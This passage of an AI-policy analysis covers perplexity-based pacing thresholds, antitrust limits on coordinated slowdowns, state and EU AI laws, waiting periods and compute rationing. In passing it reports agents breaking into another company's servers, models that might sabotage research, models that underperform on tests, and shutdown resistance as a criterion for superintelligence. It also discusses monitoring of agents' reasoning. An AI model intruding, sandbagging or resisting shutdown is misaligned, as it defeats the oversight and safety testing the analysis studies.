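| OpenAI, 30 November | Perplexity and other evaluations | Capability thresholds, without figures | Not specified | None specified | Every leading developer, if it accepts |

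None of the four is yet an agreement to slow down. The only one that companies have signed does not provide for a slowdown, and the only one with a definite measure sets no threshold at which anyone would have to stop. Anthropic stated in the prospectus for its share offering that the call to pace the frontier "does not describe our own model development or release timelines". It later decided on its own to delay training, but this did not require its rivals to do anything in return.

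Companies have made the most progress on verification. Amodei reports that Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators. This step probably came first because a company can take it alone. But an evaluator inside Anthropic reassures OpenAI only if OpenAI can learn what the evaluator found, and Anthropic removed much of the evidence from METR's last report to protect trade secrets. The companies could instead let evaluators tell rivals only whether a company has stayed within the agreed limit, which would reveal much less than a full report.

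### How perplexity works

A language model reads text one token at a time and gives a probability to every token that could come next. If it gave the token that did come next a probability of p, its error on that token is −ln p. The error is zero if the model was certain and right, and it grows as the correct token becomes more of a surprise. Log-perplexity is the average error over a test text of N tokens:

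log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N.

Perplexity is e raised to the power of the log-perplexity. If a model gives every correct token a probability of one quarter, its log-perplexity is about 1.39 and its perplexity is 4, as if it were guessing among four equally likely tokens. A lower score means better predictions.

Pachocki published OpenAI's scores on the company's own codebase. Microsoft then published a score for one of its models on the same test. The last column converts each score into the geometric average of the probabilities the model gave to the correct tokens, assuming the scores use natural logarithms.

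| Model | Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, behind the original ChatGPT | about 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 40% |
| Microsoft's MAI-2 Base | 0.819 | 44% |
| OpenAI's model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics | about 0.76 | 47% |
| Range in which Pachocki expects further transformative abilities | 0.68–0.70 | 50–51% |

Perplexity has advantages as a shared measure. Developers can keep measuring it as models improve, whereas ordinary tests become useless once every model passes them. It also takes account of better algorithms, which a limit on computing power would not. A METR employee who posts as Tenobrus made this point in a personal capacity, noting that much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using computing power more efficiently.

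Pachocki also thinks that AI could soon make large discoveries about pretraining, the stage of training that perplexity measures. His company had been giving its models open math problems for more than a year when one model suddenly began to solve them. He thinks something similar could happen in AI research as early as 2027, and that progress on monitoring is unlikely to keep up. In that case, a limit based on how many researchers a company employs, or on how much of their work is automated, could fail to apply when it was most needed, while a limit based on perplexity would still register the better model.

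A lower perplexity score would not indicate what the better model could do. Pachocki says that nobody could have predicted which abilities would appear at which score, and he does not know what will appear near 0.7. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, adds that the improvement in mathematics need not have come from lower perplexity, because many other things were improving at the same time. Developers would have to choose a limit on perplexity without knowing which danger it was meant to prevent.

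### Why the labs' figures are hard to compare

Log-perplexity is a model's average prediction error per token, and developers divide text into tokens differently. Suppose models A and B read the same passage and each has a total error of 200, but A divides the passage into 250 tokens and B into 200. A's log-perplexity is 200/250, or 0.80, while B's is 200/200, or 1.00. If the developers had agreed to stop once a model's log-perplexity fell to 0.90, A's developer would have to stop and B's could continue, although the two models predict the passage equally well.

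Dividing the error by the length of the passage solves this problem. Both models score about 0.29 bits per byte, because 200 units of error are about 289 bits. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft's AI division, has suggested that companies might report this number in future. Microsoft could compare its model directly with OpenAI's because it uses the same tokenizer (the software that divides the text) and has access to OpenAI's private test. Suleyman calls this a special case. On OpenAI's test, MAI-2 Base was roughly level with the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol.

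Scores also depend on the test text. Code is more predictable than a novel, and a model trained on more code will do better on a test made of code. Pachocki warns that OpenAI's test is a poor guide to how capable GPT-2 and GPT-3 were, because of what they were trained on. Mint's *What is perplexity metric* explains that scores are comparable when the models share both the test data and the way of dividing it into tokens. Even OpenAI's own series of scores may not be fully consistent because, as Mowshowitz notes, the company changed its tokenizer after GPT-4 and its test contains little data.

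Outsiders cannot check OpenAI's scores either, because only the company and its partners have the code. An independent evaluator could solve this by keeping a secret collection of text, running every developer's model on it and reporting bits per byte. The companies would still have to agree on what went into the collection, and each would have reason to prefer text that its own models predict poorly, because a worse score would leave it more room below the limit.

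Anthropic has not published its scores. It prefers to judge models by what they can do, but according to Mowshowitz it has not named another measure that companies could share. There may be a legal reason for its silence. Anthropic has just sold shares to the public and is in a quiet period until 14 December, and investors might ask why its prospectus omitted a number the company considered important. Nathan Calvin suspects that METR's unredacted report on Anthropic already contains the scores.

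### What a perplexity limit would miss

Reasoning step by step before answering can make a model much more capable without changing its perplexity, as Pachocki acknowledges. Mowshowitz points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar perplexity scores although they are almost three years apart, so most of the progress in between came from later stages of training. If developers had agreed in 2023 to stop somewhat below GPT-4's score, OpenAI could have built most of its reasoning models without reaching the limit.

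OpenAI therefore wants to use perplexity alongside other evaluations. This is sensible, but those evaluations would have to catch everything that perplexity misses, and companies would also have to agree on them. A company near the limit could also keep its model's perplexity the same and put more effort into improving reasoning.

The same drop in the score can reflect a larger improvement in the model when the score is already low. Some text is impossible to predict, so no model can score below a certain floor, and nobody knows where that floor is. If it is 0.60, going from 0.99 to 0.94 would remove about an eighth of the error that a better model could avoid, while going from 0.70 to 0.65 would remove half of it. Limits spaced evenly along the scale could therefore allow much larger improvements at the end than at the beginning.

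PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports another doubt from Google DeepMind researchers, that a low perplexity score does not prove a model is accurate. It adds that Pachocki did not set a first limit or a date.

### Monitoring as the condition for going on

OpenAI proposes that developers pass the first threshold only if they can monitor their models well enough. It chose this condition because models have become harder to monitor as they have become more capable. Developers now often use a second system to read the reasoning a model writes out before it acts. Pachocki gives a successor to this method as an example of a suitable milestone.

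This is a good condition for a first agreement, because a developer that cannot tell what its agents are doing cannot reliably apply its other safeguards. The attack on Hugging Face involved some agents that OpenAI was not monitoring. But the condition also needs a numerical threshold. Developers could agree, for example, that a monitor must catch 99% of the harmful actions that outside testers plant among an agent's ordinary work. Without such a threshold, one developer could announce that it had met the condition while its rivals disagreed, and the agreement would probably break down just when it began to matter. OpenAI accepts that interpreting common standards will require "some degree of judgment", so it matters who interprets them.

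The kind of limit also affects who gains. OpenAI's thresholds would stop the leading developer first, while the others caught up. The maximum rate of growth it suggested in 2023 would slow every developer that was moving faster and could leave the gaps between them largely intact. In the racing model described earlier, a smaller lead gives the leader a reason to take more risks once the race starts again. A threshold would therefore work best with a strict condition for passing it, because several developers might be waiting to pass it at once. But the leader might refuse to sign an agreement that gave away its lead.

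### Why competition law is an obstacle

Even if the developers agreed on all of this, American law might forbid it. Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements between companies that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat some agreements, including those between competitors to fix prices or restrict output, as illegal regardless of their effects. They judge most others by the "rule of reason", weighing each agreement's benefits to competition against its harms.

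The law firm Holland & Knight explains why pacing could fall into the stricter group. If three carmakers agreed not to sell a better engine until 2030, drivers would have to make do with the old one, and no carmaker would lose customers to a rival with the better engine. Developers who agreed to delay a more capable model would similarly restrict what they offer. The firm thinks a court would look very differently at a promise to fund safety research together while each company set its own timetable.

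A good motive may not do much to protect developers from antitrust law. In 1978, the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned its members from competing on price. The society argued that price competition would lead to cheap, unsafe buildings. The Court held that this was an argument against competition itself, which the Sherman Act did not allow. A court could treat an AI agreement differently because the 1978 case concerned bidding rather than catastrophic risk, but developers who say that competition makes AI unsafe would be making a similar argument.

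The National Cooperative Research and Production Act gives joint work what Holland & Knight calls partial protection from antitrust law. It requires courts to apply the rule of reason to joint ventures for research, testing or production, and it covers bodies that develop standards. A venture that notifies the government in time is also liable only for actual damages, instead of the usual triple damages. Several developers could use the Act to run a laboratory that studies how to monitor models. But the Act's definition of a joint venture generally excludes agreements that restrict the members' other research, as an agreement to slow down would.

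None of this prevents a company from slowing down by itself. Anthropic's delay and OpenAI's pauses raised no such problem, because each company decided on its own. The law is an obstacle only to the promise "we will wait if you will", which developers in an assurance game need to make to each other.

### Sharing a warning and agreeing on a date

The dispute over competition law involves two distinct kinds of cooperation among developers. They might share safety information, such as a warning that a certain trick makes a model ignore its safeguards. Or they might agree on the pace of development, for instance by promising not to train a larger model before June.

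Sharing safety information has a good precedent. In 2014, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) stated that companies could share technical information about cyberattacks without much risk under competition law. According to an analysis on the legal website Mondaq, the statement concerned information such as the signs of an attack and ways to defend against it, not prices, output, customers or business plans. A warning about a flaw in a model is similar to a warning about a flaw in a server, but the date of the next training run is much closer to a business plan.

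The leading developers already exchange some information. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were working together by April 2026 to stop Chinese companies from copying their models, according to Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026). Omeed Assefi, then acting head of the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, declined to comment on that work. He was open to "creative solutions" but wanted to keep cracking down on unlawful collaboration.

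Companies can ask the Justice Department for a business review of a step that falls between issuing a warning and setting a date, such as a joint standard for testing. They describe their plan, and the department states whether it currently intends to challenge the plan, so they learn its position before taking a legal risk. The reply does not bind a court, though, and other companies or state governments could still sue. Developers would also have to describe a definite plan, which the pacing proposals do not yet contain.

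### Do they need a waiver?

Amodei asked the government to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief lobbyist, said that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could talk about safety without a waiver and had already been working together on it for several weeks (The Indian Express).

Separating information sharing from agreements on pace resolves much of this disagreement. Lehane is probably right about sharing information. But Amodei also wants limits on the rate of progress, and he says in a footnote that some forms of coordination might need government mediation or a waiver. Such limits are much harder to fit into existing law than information sharing is.

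Most officials who have spoken about a waiver are sceptical. Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the FTC, said that "all of my alarm bells go off" when companies ask for regulation and an exemption together. He believes the rules would keep new competitors out while the exemption would let established ones cooperate. Lina Khan, who led the FTC before him, argued that existing laws deal with dangerous or defective products and contain no exception for AI. Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the Antitrust Division, said that AI companies do not have to coordinate to make safe products, and that the law does not prohibit legitimate collaboration on safety.

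Khan and Kanter's argument is convincing for faults that one company can correct, but less so for structural risk. Telling a company that it is free to wait alone does not help if it would wait only when others did too, and product liability law usually applies after somebody has been hurt.

Ferguson's concern is stronger, and smaller companies share it. Aidan Gomez, a co-founder of the Canadian developer Cohere, wrote that rules for such an important technology cannot come from "a small group of commercially aligned companies behind an antitrust waiver". Cohere competes with those companies, so Gomez has an interest in the outcome, but he would also have to live with rules he had no part in writing.

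*The “Safety” Cartel*, from the newsletter aicentral, describes how developers could hold competitors back without openly agreeing to do so. A company that helps to decide how safe a model must be before release also influences when its competitors can release theirs. Some investors own parts of several developers, which gives them a further reason to prefer less competition. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that commercial incentives can cause a race to the bottom, but objects to letting the industry police itself. Karpf points out that Anthropic was ahead of its competitors when Amodei asked everyone to slow down.

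An agreement that slows all developers equally would protect the leader's position, which may be why the leader is willing to sign. The danger can be real even if the leader benefits, but that benefit is why companies should not settle the terms in private. An antitrust waiver would be easier to defend if it covered only published limits, expired after a year or two, gave smaller developers a say and required a government official to attend the talks. It would be hard to defend if it let the companies discuss prices or decide who could enter the market.

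AI companies seem to have asked for more than Amodei's narrow waiver. *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) reported on 7 October that they had approached both Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption that would let them pursue a coordinated slowdown.

### What the agencies have done

In December 2024, the Justice Department and Federal Trade Commission withdrew their general guidance for companies on working with competitors. In February 2026, they asked for public comments on what should replace it. Their questions covered information sharing and new technologies but did not mention pacing. They had issued no replacement by July, according to aicentral.

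Stanley Woodward, who had taken charge of the Antitrust Division by September, was the most welcoming official. He thought existing law could accommodate cooperation on safety, referred to the 2014 statement on cyberattacks, and said anybody from the leading labs who raised a concern "would get a meeting". Mondaq cites a Bloomberg report that the Justice Department was also considering new guidance on AI safety.

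Competition lawyers mostly favour this approach. Evan Miller of the law firm V&E argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that companies have more room for joint safety work than the dispute over a waiver suggests. Most of the experts questioned in November for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) rejected a formal exemption but thought guidance would be useful. One warned that industries have long used safety to justify standards that suppress competition. Another, citing the engineers' case, doubted that agencies could lawfully weigh safety against a loss of competition.

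Given that doubt, a company that joined a slowdown could still face a lawsuit from a customer or competitor, even if the agencies issued guidance promising not to sue. The agencies cannot change the Sherman Act. Only Congress could remove the risk, by granting an exemption or setting the limit itself. As of 1 December 2026, there was no sign of new guidelines on collaboration, guidance on AI safety or a business review letter about pacing.

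## Do laws that bind every developer close the gap?

A legal limit avoids most of the antitrust problem because developers that obey the same law are not making a deal with one another. It also binds companies that would never have signed an agreement. How well a law addresses structural risk depends on whom it binds, whether it sets a minimum level of safety, whether anyone must consider the total risk from all developers, and who can stop a model. The laws in California, New York and the European Union cover most of the leading developers, but none limits total risk or the pace of development.

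### California makes the framework compulsory

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including later fine-tuning. Developers of these models have the heaviest duties if their revenue exceeded $500 million the year before. Each of these larger developers must publish and follow a framework that explains how it sets thresholds, applies safeguards, uses outside assessors and manages the risk from models it uses only internally. It must also report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or alert the authorities within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger.

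The law lets each company choose its own thresholds and safeguards rather than setting a level of safety that a model must reach. The company can weaken them if it publishes the revised framework and its reasons within 30 days. The law therefore permits a competitor clause, and a company that uses one as written complies with its framework. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, but the law gives nobody the power to stop a model.

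SB 53 still improves on voluntary frameworks because large developers must now write a framework and risk a fine if they ignore it. But a company can keep its legal duties small. Zvi Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic wrote a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 alongside its Responsible Scaling Policy. He takes this as a sign that companies will submit one document for the law and use another for their real decisions. A more charitable reading is that a company will promise more in a policy if a court cannot fine it for falling short. Under either reading, the more ambitious promises may remain outside the law.

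The law's definition of catastrophic risk also excludes most structural harm. It covers harm from a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. The model must also have given expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committed a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded control. If ten hospitals lost the same AI system on the same day, more than 50 patients might die, but the outage would not count because the model had done none of these things. A gradual loss of human skill would be excluded for the same reason, and also because it is not a single incident.

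California is stricter about baselines than several companies, however. The definition excludes information that is publicly available in similar form from a textbook or any other source that isn't a foundation model (a general model of the kind that chatbots run on). A company therefore cannot disregard a danger merely because a competitor's chatbot gives the same advice.

### New York and Illinois

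New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and closely follows California's law, including the $500 million revenue threshold. Developers have 72 hours to report a safety incident, and fines rise to $3 million for repeat violations. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee the developers.

The bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred large developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. This ban would have set a minimum level of safety, although a court would have had to decide what "unreasonable" meant. The version agreed with the governor leaves out the ban.

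Illinois has a similar measure, SB 315. Lawmakers behind such laws in all three states still asked developers for a pacing framework, so they probably did not expect the laws to control the race.

### The European Union can remove a model from the market

The EU's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce those rules since 2 August 2026. Extra duties apply to models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations has such risk, and the Commission can add other models. This threshold is a tenth of California's, and it applies whatever the developer's revenue.

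Article 3(65) defines systemic risk as a risk specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose models. It must have a significant impact on the EU market, because of the models' reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale through the firms that build on the models.

The definition's references to society and to spreading at scale would fit a failure that affects every hospital using the same model. But the definition requires the risk to come from what models can do, so it excludes risks from commercial haste for the same reason OpenAI's criteria do.

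Providers of these models have to test them, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. Most leading developers have chosen to show compliance by following the Code of Practice, published in July 2025. Meta refused to sign it, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. A company that does not sign is still bound by the Act and has to show compliance in another way.

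The Code again relies on a framework that each company writes for itself. Signatories must always consider four risks, and look for others: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattack; and harmful manipulation. They should also consider, among other things, a model's tendency to collude or come into conflict with other AI systems, which company frameworks rarely mention. Each company decides in advance how much risk is acceptable and must not go ahead if a model exceeds that level, but the Code sets no limit on the companies' combined risk.

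The Commission has much more power than the American states. It can evaluate a model, demand safeguards, and restrict or withdraw the model from the EU market. It can also fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with annual revenue of $20 billion, 3% is $600 million, compared with $1 million for a Californian violation. Even the larger fine might not deter a company from rushing if it could become the industry leader by doing so.

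| Law | Whom it binds | Minimum level of safety | Total risk | Who can stop a model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations, mainly those with over $500 million in revenue | None beyond the company's own framework | No limit | Nobody |
| New York's RAISE Act | Largely the same developers | None beyond the company's own framework | No limit | Nobody |
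| EU AI Act and Code | Providers of general-purpose models on the EU market, with extra duties usually above 10²⁵ operations | A duty to reduce systemic risk, with the acceptable level proposed by the company | No limit | The Commission, for models on the EU market |

The power to control which models are on the market does little about models that an American company uses only in its own laboratories. An agreement that limits only releases has the same weakness.

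### Amodei's five principles

Dario Amodei's proposals of 30 November 2026 would extend American law to these internal models. He wants companies to assess the risks whenever they start training a new frontier model or using one internally, and to disclose serious incidents. Government agencies, or organisations they license, would test the models for dangers such as biological weapons, cyberattack and loss of control. According to *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026), the government could block a release, a training run or internal use if the risk to the public was unacceptable. It would have to follow a defined procedure so that officials could not decide arbitrarily or in secret.

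Amodei's third principle would make embedded evaluators compulsory. His fourth would slow recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build more capable AI, by requiring a waiting period before a new model may help to build its successors. The fifth would tie safety standards to capability, so that authorities could stop a company from training or deploying a model that reached a certain level of ability without the protections required for that level, as Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) explains.

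The fifth principle would replace the company's own threshold with a public one. Each developer would then know that the others had to meet the same standard, as the assurance game requires. Amodei makes a similar argument when he warns that one company's defection is enough to put the public at risk. But regulators would still judge one model at a time, so the standard would not limit the total risk.

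He also wants federal law to set a minimum that states could exceed in most areas (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). Existing liability would remain in force.

### How much time would a waiting period buy?

Amodei proposes a wait of 60 to 90 days, which an agency could extend. He compares it to a control rod, which keeps the reaction in a nuclear reactor from running away (Gupta, *Anthropic CEO calls for AI ‘speed limits’, delays next frontier model*). During the wait, researchers could study the new model before using it to help build the next one. Anthropic's own wait is 14 days. The company calls it an experiment and may lengthen it, according to The Straits Times.

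The delay to AI progress is shorter than the wait, because the company continues its research with the previous model. If each new model makes research r times as fast as the one before, the work done in a wait of W days would have taken W/r days with the new model, so the delay is W(1 − 1/r) days. When r is 1.5, a 60-day wait delays progress by 20 days for each new model, and a 14-day wait delays it by less than five. Over six generations, the delays total 120 days and 28 days.

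A much more detailed calculation gives similar results. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, added the wait to the AI Futures Project's latest model of how AI research accelerates. In the model, a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) by 126 days, and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37. The 60-day wait would therefore add about a third of a year, less than the extra year or two that Amodei had hoped in September pacing would provide.

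The mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) thinks 14 days is absurdly little. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, he supposes that six more generations of Claude would follow once recursive self-improvement takes off. Even if every wait lasted the full 14 days, they would add up to only 84 days.

The 60 days could also let evaluators discover that a new model was trying to sabotage research and keep it from influencing its successor, which might matter more than four months of extra time. The case for a short wait therefore depends heavily on whether evaluators can find such behaviour in two months.

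Amodei's rule would apply to models with "significantly greater capabilities", so a company might avoid the wait by dividing one large improvement into several small ones. An agency could prevent this by comparing each model with the last one that completed a wait.

### Slowing research by rationing it

The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, tentatively proposes stronger limits in *How to pace the US frontier*. The simplest is a temporary pause in which companies would have to use all their computing power to run existing models for customers.

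A less drastic rule would set how each company divides its computing power. A company might have to spend at least 70% on serving customers and at least 25% on safety research, leaving at most 5% for making models more capable. A company with 100,000 chips could then use no more than 5,000 for capability research. It could not get around the limit by training on customers' data or buying AI-generated data from outsiders.

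Inspectors would struggle to tell safety research from capability research, because much research is both. The AI Futures Project proposes making companies publish nearly all the results and code from the safety share. A company that secretly used that share to improve its models would pay for the work itself and then have to give the benefit to its competitors. But too much openness could make the research less useful, since companies would avoid testing safety methods on their best secret algorithms. The group therefore suggests starting with a share of about 5% and raising it if the arrangement works.

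Another option resembles Amodei's waiting period but lasts nine months instead of two to three. Companies could use a model for AI research only if it had finished training at least that long ago. The public would probably get new models before the laboratories could use them for research, which would give society more time to react. People who doubt that AI speeds up research much have little reason to object, because if they are right, the rule would slow research only slightly. In the formula above, the loss likewise approaches zero as r approaches one.

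If governments could run it well, the group would prefer a rule that limits risk directly. Embedded evaluators would estimate each company's chance of causing an existential catastrophe in the coming period, and the government would set a maximum. In the group's example, an unrestricted race carries a 75% chance that AI irreversibly takes over, and regulation reduces this to about 40% while keeping the United States ahead of China. With three leading companies, that allows each one a risk of roughly 1% a month. If the risks are independent, the combined risk reaches 40% in about 17 months.

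This is the only one of the proposals that starts from the total and divides it among companies. Its numbers are invented for illustration, but they are alarming, and the group compares them with the limit for aircraft, one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. Starting from a total makes the trade-off visible, and a company gets credit for a slower, safer method even if its competitors are also dangerous.

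### A ban

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. It would permanently ban superintelligent AI and pause advanced AI development until a federal agency existed to protect the public, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). The bill's criteria for superintelligence include the ability to accelerate AI research, to enter secured systems without authorisation, and to keep operating when a person tries to shut it down.

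The ban's scope depends largely on how many of these criteria a model has to meet. If one were enough, the ban would cover models in use today, because AI already speeds up research at Anthropic and OpenAI's agents have broken into another company's servers. If a model had to meet all of them, developers could come very close to the limit without breaking the law.

A ban would leave a company less room than Amodei's plan does to argue that its own model is an exception. It would also remove the prize that developers are racing for, at least within American jurisdiction. Amodei rejects even a pause. Andrew Yoon of the non-profit CivAI objects that companies could still get dangerously close to full recursive self-improvement under Amodei's plan (Common Dreams, 2026).

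### Can the rules be fair, competent and up to date?

Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the AI video company Argil, argues that rules which only companies with large legal teams can follow would let those companies write the rules and exclude everyone else (quoted in Freedom Bunker). California's revenue threshold partly addresses this objection, because it exempts start-ups from the main duties until their revenue passes it. The proposed division of computing power would also take the same proportion from every frontier developer.

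There is better evidence that large companies try to influence what the rules require. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI praises Amodei's essay but notes that Anthropic's lobbyists have promoted only one federal bill, an industry draft from October that would have restricted the government's power to block models except where they posed an imminent catastrophic danger. Bullock suggests that somebody write the strong bill Amodei describes and see whether Anthropic supports it, which would be a fairer test of the company's intentions than its essays or its critics' suspicions.

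Regulators may also lack the skill to judge a model. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield, researchers at the AI Futures Project, argue that neither scientists nor officials can reliably predict a model's dangers. Approving models one at a time could therefore legitimize dangerous development. Mowshowitz similarly worries that a determined company could write mandatory risk reports to look good.

Rules based on simple quantities need less judgement, because an inspector can check how many chips served customers, or when a model finished training, without knowing how dangerous the model is. But such rules are crude. The AI Futures Project points out that a rule fixing a share of computing power gains most of its time early, when models are weaker, although time would be more valuable later. The group also thinks a government could more easily punish a company it disliked through risk assessments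 than through these simpler rules. More generally, Le Pogam notes that Amodei does not say how to constrain the regulators themselves.

Donald Trump's main objection is that regulation would slow American companies in their race with China. Slower development would also delay useful products. The AI Futures plan partly limits this delay by letting companies keep selling their existing models, and it requires them to devote most of their computing power to doing so. It would still delay discoveries that need better models, so the case for slowing down depends on how large the danger is.

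Thresholds based on computing power become outdated quickly. Suppose better methods cut the computing needed to train an equally capable model by two-thirds each year. A model that needs 10²⁶ operations today would need about 1.1 × 10²⁵ in two years, far below California's threshold, and would fall below the EU's a year later. The Commission can change its threshold and designate individual models without new legislation. In California, the Department of Technology will recommend changes every year, but the legislature has to adopt them. A limit based on measured capability would last longer if developers could not train their models to underperform in the tests.

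### What could Congress pass?

Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027. In one exit poll, 56% of voters said AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote. Any bill still needs Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in both chambers to override a veto, and he has repeatedly rejected mandatory rules. Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, expects a veto and told Stanton that a bipartisan approach is possible but unlikely. Sanders thinks Trump could still be persuaded because he "changes his mind every day" (McQue, 2026, *Regulating AI will be a top priority for congressional Democrats*).

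Democrats could also attach AI rules to bills Congress must pass every year. Claims Journal's *Democrats Planning Flood of AI Bills When They Take Control of Congress* (2026) quotes Ed Mills, an analyst at the investment bank Raymond James, who thinks that legislation is much more likely than people expect and that a crisis could build enough support to overcome the president's opposition. Even without a new law, committee chairs will be able to make executives testify about how they balance speed against safety.

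The parties agree to some extent. Ted Cruz, the Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee until January, hopes for common ground on catastrophic risk, according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly*. The FRONTIER Act, which the Republican Jay Obernolte introduced in June, has 11 co-sponsors from both parties. It would require incident reports, independent audits and continuing safety assessments. It would also let the commerce secretary suspend a model's development, release or internal use if the model presented "an imminent catastrophic risk".

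That power would cover the unreleased models that European and state law largely leave out. But the word "imminent" creates the same difficulty as OpenAI's requirement that a harm be instantaneous or irremediable. If competition shortens every developer's tests by a week each year, there is no imminent danger until one of the rushed models presents one.

Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53 and enters the House in January, now wants federal safety standards that outsiders verify, with fines for violations. These standards would set a minimum level of safety, which his California law does not. Reporting and auditing have the broadest support, so the most likely federal law would, like California's, require companies to write frameworks and let others check them. Limits on the pace of AI development have much less support, and a ban would have to get past a president who wants American companies to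 go faster.

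## Which tools act on the whole system instead of one company?

Even if a federal law required frameworks and audits, officials would check one company at a time. Bank supervisors mostly did the same until crises showed that banks that look sound individually can bring one another down. Supervisors have since developed tools for watching the whole system. Companies in other dangerous industries have found ways to learn from one another's mistakes and share the cost of disasters.

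### How sound banks can make a fragile system

Suppose ten banks each own bonds worth 100 and owe 94. Each bank's capital, which is what it owns minus what it owes, is 6% of its assets, and the rules require at least 5%. The bonds then lose 2% of their value, so each bank owns 98 and has capital of 4, or about 4.1%. To get back to 5%, each bank has to reduce its assets to 80, so it sells bonds worth 18 and uses the money to repay debt.

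Suppose also that every 100 of bonds sold lowers the price by 1%. If only one bank sells, the price barely moves and the bank ends up at about 4.8%. If all ten sell, the price falls by another 1.8% and each bank ends up at about 3.3%, which is worse than before it sold anything, so each then has to sell more.

*Towards a macroprudential framework for financial supervision and regulation?* (Borio, 2003) uses this kind of spiral to distinguish two approaches to supervision. A microprudential supervisor checks whether each bank could survive a shock of a given size. A macroprudential supervisor also accounts for how the banks' own reactions affect the size of the shock. Preparedness frameworks are microprudential in this sense, because a company tests its model without considering how its rivals will react.

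A macroprudential supervisor first decides how large a loss the whole system can tolerate, then sets each bank's limits according to how much the bank adds to that loss. A microprudential supervisor sets limits bank by bank, without a limit for the whole system. Borio also considers it microprudential to compare a bank with its peers, because the average bank may be taking too much risk. A competitor clause has the same flaw, since a company can match its competitors while all of them become more dangerous.

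Borio adds that a system can be sound even if some banks fail, and that supervisors who try to prevent every failure may become too protective. For AI, this suggests watching the organisations whose mistakes would spread, which need not be the largest. For example, the testing firm Irregular tests models for several leading developers, but a law that selects developers by revenue would not cover it.

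### Stress tests across a whole system

In an ordinary stress test, a supervisor gives each bank a scenario, such as a deep recession, and checks whether the bank would have enough capital left. In a system-wide test, the supervisor also asks what each firm would do and works out the combined effect of those actions. The Bank of England's first such exercise, completed in 2024, found that some investment funds were counting on loans that banks did not intend to make.

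The Bank of England's second exercise, on private markets, is due to end in 2027. Claims Journal's *Bank of England Considers Stress Testing AI's Effect on the Financial Sector* (2026) reports that turmoil caused by AI is one option for the next, though the Bank had not decided. Officials worry that AI trading agents could all respond to a fall in prices in the same way and make it worse, much as the ten banks did.

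The Bank has firmer plans for cyberattacks. Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026) reports that the Bank's 2027 test of how firms cope with disruption will include a scenario involving the most capable AI models. In October, an industry group simulated the disruption of a global cloud provider. Financial authorities plan to rehearse in December how they would coordinate during several AI incidents at once.

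A supervisor could run a similar exercise on hospitals, power companies and other users of AI. In the scenario, a widely used model might give unreliable answers for three days before its developer withdraws it. The supervisor would ask each organisation for its plan, combine the plans and send back the result. Suppose all ten hospitals in a city planned to switch to the same second model, but its supplier had room for only three of them. Each plan would look sensible on its own, and the supervisor would find the shortage only by comparing them. Repeating the exercise every year could also show whether hospitals were becoming less able to work without AI.

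To do this, the supervisor would need a register of which organisations use which models for which tasks, including models inside software bought from other companies. It would also need the power to make organisations provide this information. The Bank of England can require it from banks, but no authority seems able to require it in every sector that might use the same model.

Even in finance, the data are poor. The Financial Stability Board (FSB, 2025), an international group of financial authorities, proposed direct and indirect indicators for tracking AI adoption. According to Insurance Journal's *AI's Growth Leaves Financial Regulators Struggling to Catch Up* (2025), the FSB also warned that dependence on outside suppliers and correlations between markets are especially hard to monitor, partly because data are limited. *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial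 firms* (Wraight, 2026) takes its headline figure from an official survey. The figure suggests that firms rely on outside AI for many of their most important systems, but a supervisor would also need to know how many rely on the same supplier.

### Limits on concentration and duties for suppliers

Banking rules generally stop a bank from risking more than a quarter of its core capital on one borrower. An equivalent for AI would limit how many essential services rely on one model.

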